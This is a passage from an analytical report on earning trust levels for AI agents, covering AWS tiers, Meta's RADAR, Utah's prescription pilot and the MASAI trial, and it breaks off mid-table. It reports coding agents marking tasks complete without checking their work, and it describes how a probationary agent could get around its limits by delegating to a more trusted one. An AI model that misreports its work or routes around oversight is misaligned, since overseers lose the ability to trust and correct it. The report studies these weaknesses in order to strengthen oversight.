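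Running an action in a container first would help little when its only purpose is to change something outside the container. If the shop's agent ran a refund to see its effects, the customer would already have the money, and a stand-in server would show only that the agent had tried to pay. A gate has to evaluate a refund from the request, the order and the proposed amount before anything runs.

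## Trust levels earned through a track record

Even when a gate can't test a refund in advance, it can use the agent's record of past refunds. A trust level gives the agent standing permission based on that record. The shop then needs rules for raising and lowering an agent's trust level, and it needs to know how much a clean record proves.

### AWS's four tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026, sets out a complete design. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions, using a weighted average of five measures:

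- Accuracy (25%) is how often the agent completes its tasks correctly.
- Safety (20%) is how well it stays within its limits and keeps to permitted tools.
- Consistency (20%) is how stable its pattern of tool use is.
- Compliance (20%) is how well it reasons before acting and follows content rules.
- Efficiency (15%) is how well it avoids needless retries and wasted resources.

The average determines the agent's tier:

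| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Score to enter | Score for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with two tools | – | – |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Also write, but a person approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, while software flags anomalies for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with audits only afterwards | 96 | 91 |

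Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in testing. To move up, it has to keep its score above the entry level for a whole window of 50 actions. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum or if the software detects a prompt injection. The detector looks for known attack phrases in the agent's tool calls, so a customer might be able to get an agent demoted by writing such a phrase in a complaint that the agent then copies into a ticket.

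The five-point gap between entry and demotion keeps an agent from switching repeatedly between tiers. If 71 were the only boundary for T3, an agent whose score hovered around 71 would gain and lose tools every few actions. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it for the same reason. If accuracy is the share of tasks completed correctly, each failure in the window lowers the average by half a point. An agent that had just entered T3 would then need about ten more failures among its last 50 tasks to drop out.

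The average is lenient. An agent with perfect scores on the other four measures could fail seven of its last 50 tasks and still score 96.5, which is enough for T4. An agent with a safety score of zero and perfect scores on everything else would average 80, which is enough for T3. The separate safety minimum is meant to prevent this and works like a mandatory condition, but AWS does not give its value. Human decisions also limit the safety score, so if operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, the score can't exceed 70.

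An agent on probation could get around its limits by handing work to a more trusted agent. To prevent this, AWS's design gives a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. If a T2 customer-service agent asks a T4 payments agent to make a large refund, the gate treats the refund as a T2 action and a person has to approve it. AWS's gateway enforces the tiers and hides any tool that the current tier rules out entirely.

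AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template. It reports no results from using them, so there is no evidence yet on how often T4 agents cause harm or whether 50 actions is a sensible window.

### The Digital Apprentice

AWS's promotion rule depends only on the score. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also requires a person to authorise each promotion, and it grades each of an agent's skills separately. For each skill, the agent starts by only observing. It then produces isolated drafts, all of which a person reviews, and after that it produces outputs that take effect once a person approves them. At the highest level, the agent uses the skill on its own under continuous monitoring.

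A person can end the observation stage without any numerical test. Every later promotion depends on the *correction rate*, ρ, which is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct:

promote = (ρ now < ρ three windows ago) and (ρ now ≤ limit) and (quality check passes) and (a person authorises it)

The quality check applies only if the organisation has a validated program for scoring outputs. It requires a set share of the outputs in the window to reach a minimum score.

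Suppose the shop uses windows of 100 draft replies and a correction limit of 5%. If staff correct 12, 9, 6 and 3 replies in four successive windows, the last rate is lower than the first and below the limit, so the skill qualifies once somebody authorises it. The software can lower the skill's level without authorisation, and does so if the correction rate rises above a separate limit or if new requests look too different from those the agent has handled before. To regain its level, the skill has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation.

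The formula is flawed because it always requires the correction rate to fall. A skill that staff never correct has a rate of zero in every window, so it can never move up, and neither can a skill with a steady rate of 1%. Requiring only that the rate has not risen would fix this. Weber and Taneja also leave the window size and limits to each organisation, and their pilot measured the quality of written outputs but did not test the promotion rule.

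Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) make a similar proposal in *The Agentic Company OS*. Only a person may raise a skill's trust level, while ordinary software may lower it after a severe decline in performance. Language models can't edit the setting. A sales agent could then assess potential customers without supervision but only draft contracts, not carry them out. The proposal comes from a position paper and is untested, and it leaves open how ordinary successes and failures should change a level.

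Slow promotion and automatic demotion make sense if promoting an agent by mistake could do far more harm than demoting it by mistake. After a mistaken demotion, the shop has to give some extra approvals. The balance changes where delay is itself dangerous, as in a network failure that gets worse by the second.

### Counting actions or counting weeks

A promotion rule needs numbers, and few proposals give any. Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, do so for software releases. CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery, is the automated process that tests new code and releases it, often to a small share of users first. Their agents judge whether to continue a release or reverse it, and they advance through four tiers:

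| Promotion | New permission | Required record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation to approval | Act if a person approves | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations |
| Approval to narrow autonomy | Act alone within limits, such as reversing a release that reaches at most 20% of traffic | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions |
| Narrow to conditional full autonomy | Act alone in general, with a kill switch and continuous audit | 95% success over 100 deployments, with no policy violations |

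The case study ran on a fixed schedule: two weeks of observation, two weeks of approvals and four weeks of narrow autonomy. No agent reached the top tier, so the study did not test the last criterion. The results are partly simulated. People overrode 12.6% of the agents' decisions according to the table, but 14.3% according to the text. Both figures exceed the 10% disagreement allowed for the second promotion, although the rate may have been lower during the approval stage.

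Other schemes set a minimum time. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an agent spends at least two weeks as a read-only "Intern", then at least four weeks as a "Junior", whose every action needs approval. To become a "Senior", it must also have more than 95% of its recommendations accepted. A Senior acts and notifies people afterwards. To become a "Principal", it needs eight weeks without a critical incident and more than 99% accuracy. Each promotion also requires a security assessment and the approval of named owners, and any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. Meta's code review, covered in the next section, also uses a 60-day record for automated sources.

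A waiting period gives slow problems time to appear, such as a customer complaint that arrives a month after a bad refund. But it doesn't measure how much the agent did in that time. An agent that acts once a day would finish an eight-week wait with 56 actions, while a busy one might have 50,000, so the two records would provide very different amounts of evidence.

### What a clean record proves

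Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each action and its failures are independent. The chance that it completes n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask for the highest value of p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

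p ≈ 3/n

After 50 actions without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%, and after 100 it could be as high as 3%. The release criteria also allow some failures, which raises the bound considerably. The table shows exact bounds for both cases.

| Actions in the record | Bound with no failures | Bound with the most failures the criterion allows |
|---|---|---|
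| 30 | 9.5% | 28% (4 failures) |
| 50 | 5.8% | 20% (5 failures) |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% (5 failures) |

An agent can thus earn the top tier when its true failure rate could still be as high as one deployment in ten. If the same 100 deployments include no policy violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%. These rates may be acceptable if the failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, as when an agent halts a good release and someone has to restart it.

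Showing that expensive failures are rare takes a much longer record. To show that fewer than one action in 10,000 fails, an agent needs about 30,000 actions without a failure. At the shop's 0.022% threshold for asking about an invoice, the agent would need about 13,500 payments without a failure before it could pay similar invoices on its own. Demonstrating even the Cloud Security Alliance's 99% accuracy takes about 300 actions without a mistake.

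Repeated testing also lets weak agents pass. An agent that breaks a policy in 1% of deployments has a 37% chance of completing any given 100 deployments without a violation. If the software checks after every deployment whether the last 100 were free of violations, the agent will eventually pass, after about 173 deployments on average. Checking separate blocks of 100, as the Digital Apprentice does with its windows, raises the average only to about 273. The person who authorises the promotion should therefore see the failed windows as well as the one that passed.

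### New models and new tasks

The 3/n rule applies to future actions only if they resemble the recorded ones and come from the same agent. A model update can change how often an agent fails and how it fails. AWS acknowledges that an update can make an accurate agent unreliable by the next day, but its design has no rule that lowers the agent's tier after an update. Changes to the prompt, configuration or tools trigger a set of tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. An agent that passes can keep its tier. This seems inconsistent with the rule that new agents start on probation whatever their test results.

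The strictest approach is to reset an agent's trust level after every update, but then the agent may never build up a long record. At 100 actions a day, 30,000 clean actions take 300 days, and Auto mode's default reviewer model changed sooner than that.

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes replaying the same tasks with the old and new versions of an agent and demoting the agent if the new version does worse. This is quicker than starting the track record again, and it can reveal a large decline. But a hundred replayed tasks can't reliably reveal a new fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions, so a good replay result is a better reason to keep a low-risk permission than a high-risk one.

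New tasks cause the same difficulty even when the model stays the same. Promotion often creates new tasks, because it unlocks actions the agent could not take while earning the promotion. In AWS's T1, an agent can only read and list, so its record contains no direct evidence of how it writes or deletes.

In the Digital Apprentice pilot, a language model scored an agent's professional advice on six qualities. When requests moved to a new topic, the average fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for offering a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. A different way of generating the advice brought the average back to 0.957. The test used about 40 prompts, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, so it illustrates how a new topic can weaken an agent's advice but doesn't show how often this happens.

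Grading each skill separately prevents a good record at one task from earning an agent more autonomy at another, but it leaves less evidence for each grade. If an agent's 1,000 clean actions all count towards one level, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If they are spread evenly over ten skills, each skill has 100 actions and a bound of 3%. Grouping similar skills would recover some of the evidence, but the grouped tasks may turn out to fail differently.

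### Failures that nobody records

A track record contains only detected failures. If a reviewer catches a share r of an agent's mistakes, the recorded failure rate is r times the true one, and the upper bound on the true rate after n actions with no recorded failures becomes about 3/(rn). If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as the human testers did in Anthropic's test, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% even after 100 actions without a correction. That reviewer would correct only 2.7% of all actions by an agent that got 20% of them wrong, so the agent would almost certainly pass the 90% agreement test for narrow autonomy.

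The reviewer's attention may also decline as the record improves, because someone who has approved 200 good refunds in a row has less reason to read the next one. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped looking. AWS's cap on the safety score is vulnerable to the same problem, because operators who approve everything never lower it.

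Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, in which the organisation inserts known mistakes to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the shop adds 20 wrong refunds to the queue and the reviewer catches 10, the agent's real failure rate is probably about twice the recorded one. The seeded mistakes have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the shop will overestimate its reviewer. AWS's design also inserts synthetic cases, but to test the agent. The software compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones, so the test doesn't rely on a reviewer.

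Records become even less reliable if they count a task as successful because the agent reported finishing it. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 coding sessions by one developer and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code (plausible range 17% to 36%) ended without any check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after an edit, 186 of them with no check in between. Their method counts any check that ran, even one that failed, so the share with evidence of working code could be lower than these figures suggest.

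One proposal would let agents delegate work through chains of subagents, with people auditing only samples, once independent checks support at least 95% of claims that a task is complete. In the recorded sessions, checks supported 42% of these claims.

Higher trust levels also produce less evidence about an agent's reliability. In confirmation mode, a person sees every action, but in AWS's T4, people review actions only afterwards. If they audit a random 10% of actions, the agent must take ten times as many to support the same bound on its failure rate, or about 300,000 for a rate below one in 10,000. Complaints or outages may reveal serious failures without an audit, but less obvious failures may go unnoticed.

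### Microsoft's network agents

Trust levels are well suited to computer networks because software can often measure whether a repair worked. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents from Microsoft's Azure networking group that diagnose and repair faults in a production cloud network. One agent classifies the incident, another plans the repair, and a third carries it out. A fourth compares the state of the equipment with the plan, checks whether the fault returns, and reverses the change if the repair has failed.

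The system has five levels:

- At level 0, the agent suggests an action and a person carries it out.
- At level 1, the agent carries it out after a person approves it.
- At level 2, the agent acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards.
- At level 3, the agent handles approved categories of incident without human involvement.
- At level 4, it can also refine its own operating procedures.

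To move up a trust level, an agent must meet set thresholds for a minimum period on five measures: its success rate, how quickly it resolves incidents, how often it acts unnecessarily, how often the system reverses its actions, and how often people overrule it. Unlike AWS's weighted score, this rule doesn't let speed make up for a high rate of reversals.

If too many repairs in one category of incident fail within a set time, the agent drops to a lower trust level for that category only. An agent that starts mishandling faulty routers can therefore keep its permission to repair load balancers. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can fall back to level 0. Repeated human overrides prompt a review, which may also end in demotion.

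Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human intervention, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, none of those affected customers, and there were no critical incidents. The system covers only some types of incident and leaves unfamiliar failures to engineers, so the 90% does not apply to all incidents. Some of the speedup may also come from the agents handling the simpler cases.

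These are the developer's own results, and Malik publishes neither the number of incidents nor the promotion thresholds. The missing count matters most for the claim of no critical incidents, because the true rate of critical incidents could still be up to 3% after 100 repairs without one, but only up to 0.003% after 100,000.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In medicine, a trust level can have legal force. According to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), Utah agreed on 6 January 2026 to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The system can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment, change an old one or renew controlled drugs. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and checks an outside database for a more recent prescription. Then it asks about side effects, other medicines and changes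 in health. If the database shows a different dose, for example, the case goes to a doctor.

Published accounts differ on when the system may proceed alone. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then a random 10% of later cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) refers instead to the first 250 patients, with no separate count for each category. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, summarises the contract's three phases:

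1. A doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. For the rest of the 12-month agreement, there is a monthly review.

In Fortune's version, the system would have to earn trust separately for each kind of drug, while under the agreement it would earn trust for all of them together. Results from 250 patients who mostly renewed blood-pressure tablets could therefore also end advance review for drugs the system had hardly handled. Even if doctors found no serious errors in the first phase, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or one patient in 83. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

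The licensing board wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in phase one, with a doctor reviewing every refill. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

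Results for the first five months came out in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reported. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. In automatic mode, those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy without that information, though they would not necessarily have harmed anyone.

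The 91% is lower than the 99.2% agreement with human clinicians that Doctronic had cited before the pilot. The 99.2% came from the company's comparison of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the pilot's sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors supplied the judgements. The state has started an independent review.

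The pilot was still in its first phase when those results came out. If that was because it had not reached the 250-patient limit, the system was handling fewer than 50 patients a month. At that pace, the 1,000 patients of phase two would take more than 20 months, longer than the whole agreement. The pilot may end before it produces much evidence about renewals that no doctor has seen in advance.

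According to Drug Topics (2026), prescriptions in the later phases will still list a Doctronic doctor as the prescriber even though the system makes the decision. A doctor's name on a prescription will then no longer mean that a doctor reviewed it.

Utah has since widened the programme. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new pilots included acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

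In November the state also published a draft law that defines meaningful review by a clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the clinician must assess the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and must be able to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, and reviewing more cases than the clinician has time to judge don't qualify. Reviewing phase-two decisions after the fact therefore wouldn't count, even if doctors read every one. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and a good record alone would not exempt them from this requirement.

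## Using predicted risk to decide how much human review is needed

Utah's plan reduces review as the system builds up a track record, regardless of the prescription. An organisation can also predict the risk of each case and have people review the riskiest ones most closely. Meta does this with code changes, and a Swedish trial did it with the mammograms of more than 50,000 women. Both have published outcomes, but only the trial randomly assigned cases to automated or standard review.

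### Meta's RADAR

At most large software companies, a colleague reads each code change before it joins the shared codebase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; "diff" is Meta's word for a code change), which releases some changes before anyone has read them.

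RADAR uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely a change is to cause problems, mainly *production incidents* (failures in Meta's live services). The model expresses this risk as a percentile, so a threshold at the 5th percentile admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk, and a threshold at the 50th admits the lowest-risk half.

A percentile threshold sets the share of changes that qualify, while the expected-cost rule limits the chance of harm. If new tools made every change twice as risky and Meta recalculated its percentiles, the safer half would still qualify.

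The default threshold depends on where a change comes from:

| Source of the change | Risk threshold | Does an AI reviewer read each change? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | None | No | Meta approves the transformation once |
| AI-written bulk edit | 20th percentile | Yes | Meta approves the setup |
| Runbook for an AI agent | 20th percentile, or 50th if on a trusted list | Yes | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
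| Human author | 5th percentile | Yes | Eligible author, no restricted files |

A fixed transformation is a program that makes the same mechanical edit wherever it applies, such as replacing an outdated function across thousands of files. Its output doesn't depend on a language model, so Meta checks the program rather than each edit. A *runbook* is a prewritten prompt with instructions for Meta's coding agent, RACER, on how to do one kind of job, such as removing unused code. RACER's output can vary between runs, so every change needs its own check.

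Each runbook's changes must also have caused no incidents over the previous 60 days, and people must rarely have rejected them or undone them after release. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment. Meta also requires a minimum number of changes, but doesn't publish it. This minimum matters because daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook. A runbook that makes 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident could still have a true incident rate of up to 0.5%, while at 2,000 changes a day the limit is 0.0025%.

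The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Removing unused code, adding tests and changing formatting count as safe, while logic errors and security holes count as risks. The reviewer can approve a change only if every edit is in a safe category and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be faulty, so the threshold doesn't correspond to a known probability.

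The checks on each path are mandatory, but each part of the company can adjust them. One part has set the risk threshold for automated changes so loosely that it relies almost entirely on the AI reviewer.

The process has three possible outcomes:

- **No human review.** An automated change that passes goes out after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human-written change has to pass a second, stricter set of checks to reach this outcome.
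- **Review after release.** If a human-written change passes only the first set, its author may release it immediately and a colleague reads it later.
- **Review before release.** Any other change waits for a person, as in confirmation mode.

### Why RADAR's low incident rate is hard to interpret

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their account. Engineers reverted the reviewed changes one third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents one fiftieth as often. These figures come from the developers. They show that the system can handle a very large volume and that the changes it handles seldom cause incidents. They don't show that RADAR finds faults better than a human reviewer, because Meta gives it the changes least likely to have faults.

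Selection alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues illustrate what the risk model is built to do with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 changes cause incidents. The 10,000 flagged changes would include 60 of them (0.6%), and the other 90,000 would include 40 (about 0.04%). The unflagged changes would have about one fourteenth of the incident rate of the flagged ones even if reviewers treated both groups identically. Most of RADAR's thresholds are much stricter, and it also excludes sensitive code, so selection could explain much or all of the fiftyfold difference.

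Picking safe changes is still valuable, but to decide whether people can stop reading them, Meta needs to know what a human reviewer would have caught. According to a footnote, experts at the company examined every incident and apparently concluded that human review would not have caught any of them. The experts judged with hindsight, though, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were.

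The denominator of the published rates also includes about 204,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not release itself. If every revert and incident came from the changes it did release, the rates per released change would be about 1.6 times as high. Reverts would then be just over half as frequent as among other changes, and incidents about one thirty-first as frequent.

Meta later relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making releases less safe, but they don't say how much automation increased because they give no earlier approval rate. No comparable group of changes kept the old threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. The safety figures combine all 535,290 changes from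 before and after the switch, so they might not show it if the newly eligible changes were several times riskier than the rest.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's median about 77% shorter. If they mean 3.3 times as long, it was about 70% shorter. The time spent in review fell by a more plausible 35%. Selection also affects these comparisons, because people can probably review simple changes faster than complicated ones.

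### The MASAI trial

Breast screening has a similar shortage of reviewers. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a risk score could identify which scans need a second reader.

The trial ran in Sweden's national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's scan, software randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave the scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the system failed to produce a score, the scan went through standard double reading, so a software failure never reduced the amount of review.

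Radiologists, not the AI, decided which women to call back for more tests. They could see the AI's score and, for scans that scored 8 or more, marks over suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall women whose scans were in the highest-scoring 1% or so, except for obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they often overruled the system.

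The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers that screening detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
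| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading detected 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms was almost the same.

Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Detections of low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

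The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. They estimated that it led to 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The whole interval is within the limit, so AI-supported reading met this criterion. The interval also includes zero difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

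The trial also does not isolate the effect of using a score to assign readers, because the radiologists in the AI group saw the scores and marks too. Removing a second reader is unlikely to help find more cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier estimate that two readers detect 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. The additional detections in MASAI therefore probably came from the scores and marks. A hospital that used the score only to remove second readers might save as much work but find fewer cancers than before.

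The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and the scans were read at a single centre by mostly experienced radiologists. Results might differ in a country with different equipment or less experienced radiologists.

### Scans that no person reads

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI. Lång and colleagues published an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which gives an idea of what that reader contributes at each level of risk. In the AI group, the detected cancers were distributed as follows:

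| AI score | Scans | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists had to read about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer, which takes about 100 hours at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Leaving these scans unread would have cut the remaining readings in the AI group by two thirds. However, the six cancers found in these scans, 2.5% of those detected, would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening or until the woman had symptoms. That is about 150 cancers per million women screened, although with only six cases the true figure could plausibly be from 55 to 330.

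Researchers had been considering a no-reader rule for years. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, simulated it on 2,652 existing scans, 653 of which showed cancer. Clearing every scan with a score of 5 or less without a human reading would have cut the reading by 47% and left 7% of the scans with cancer unread. With a cut-off of 2, the figures were 17% and 1%.

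*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a newer study of 30,724 three-dimensional scans from Norway's screening programme. The study estimated that if radiologists read only the scans the AI rated high-risk, they would do about 70% less reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Both studies applied the rule to old scans, so it did not affect any woman's care.

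The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy on new patients in which AI classified low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. According to CenterWatch's trial listing, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, radiologists were to read only the scans that scored above 7.

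Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. There were about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer detected, compared with roughly one in MASAI, where the AI group had 83 more recalls and detected 76 more cancers.

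The increase in detection was highly significant (p < 0.001), which would not be possible for a difference this small between two separate groups of women, so the researchers probably applied both strategies to the same scans. That would make the comparison fair, because the women would be the same under both strategies. But standard reading would also have protected the women whose scans the AI cleared, so the trial would not show what happens when nobody reads a woman's scans.

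Allegretto doesn't report how many cancers were among the cleared scans. We can't infer this number from the higher overall detection rate, because extra cancers found in the scans that radiologists read could outnumber any missed in the cleared ones. A programme could also give radiologists AI support on the riskier scans and keep one reader for the rest, as MASAI did. The fairest test of a no-reader rule would compare it with that arrangement rather than with double reading without AI.

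Keeping the threshold accurate also matters more when no human reads the scan. MASAI's designers expected about a tenth of scans to score 10, but only 7.2% did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, where it did not affect patients' care. The data differed enough from the earlier scans that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A poorly set threshold would leave some women with only one reader in a programme like MASAI, but could leave them with none under a no-reader rule.

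*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can serve as the second reader.

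A risk score can also add scrutiny after people have found nothing. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, some women with normal-looking mammograms but high AI scores had an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among high-scoring women who did not have the extra scan.

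### What random assignment can show

Meta's figure of one fiftieth compares cases that a score selected as safe with the cases left over. MASAI's data show how misleading such a comparison can be. In the earlier analysis, radiologists detected about 1 cancer per 1,000 women whose scans had one reader and 72 per 1,000 whose scans had two, so the first rate was about one seventy-fourth of the second. This difference doesn't show that removing a reader prevents cancer, because the AI had sent the suspicious scans to two readers.

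MASAI avoids the problem because the researchers randomly assigned women to groups before the AI scored anything. Each group contained a similar mix of low-risk and high-risk women, and the researchers compared everyone in one group with everyone in the other. They also tracked interval cancers in both groups, so they could count cancers that every reader had missed. Meta's records include a fault only if somebody notices it, and Adams and colleagues point out that engineers may fix one without ever recording an incident.

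Comparing a programme before and after it adopts AI is less reliable than a randomised trial, because equipment, staff and patients may change at the same time. The *Ten Years* review found that such comparisons reported larger improvements in cancer detection than the randomised trial did, and advises caution about them.

A randomised trial leaves some risks untested. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to test for a 20% increase in interval cancers, and a much rarer harm would need a larger trial. MASAI's results also apply only to one version of the software and to radiologists who were new to it. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely on AI too much as they get used to it. Only continued monitoring would detect that, and operational records like Meta's are useful for such monitoring.

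Meta could run a similar trial by taking changes that pass all of RADAR's checks and randomly sending half of them to human reviewers as well. Suppose that one in 10,000 of these changes causes an incident when a person reviews it. The trial would then need about 235,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. RADAR has already handled more changes than the two groups combined, but people would need to read 235,000 changes that the system would otherwise have released. A trial that counted reverts could be smaller if, as seems likely, they are more common than incidents. To test the relaxed threshold, Meta would need to randomise only the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the old threshold would have sent to a person.

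## What human confirmation catches and when it is requested

The radiologists in MASAI read scans as their job, at a pace their programme had planned for. People who approve an agent's actions are usually busy with something else and may give each question a few seconds. A question can prevent harm only if the agent asks it at the right moment and the person notices that something is wrong.

### Which actions need a person's approval

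In September 2026, OpenAI released Dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations through the apps a user connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the agent does on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists rules that users write themselves and a separate check before the agent acts.

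Purchases have a stricter rule. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that OpenAI added in November, requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The payment network issues a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, only after the user approves, so an agent that skipped this step would have no number to pay with.

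Mistral, a French AI company, requires confirmation for a broader range of actions by its office agent, Work. According to the company's *Safety and approvals*, Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The table compares these rules with an older one for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which operated websites through a browser.

| Action | Product | When the agent asks |
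|---|---|---|
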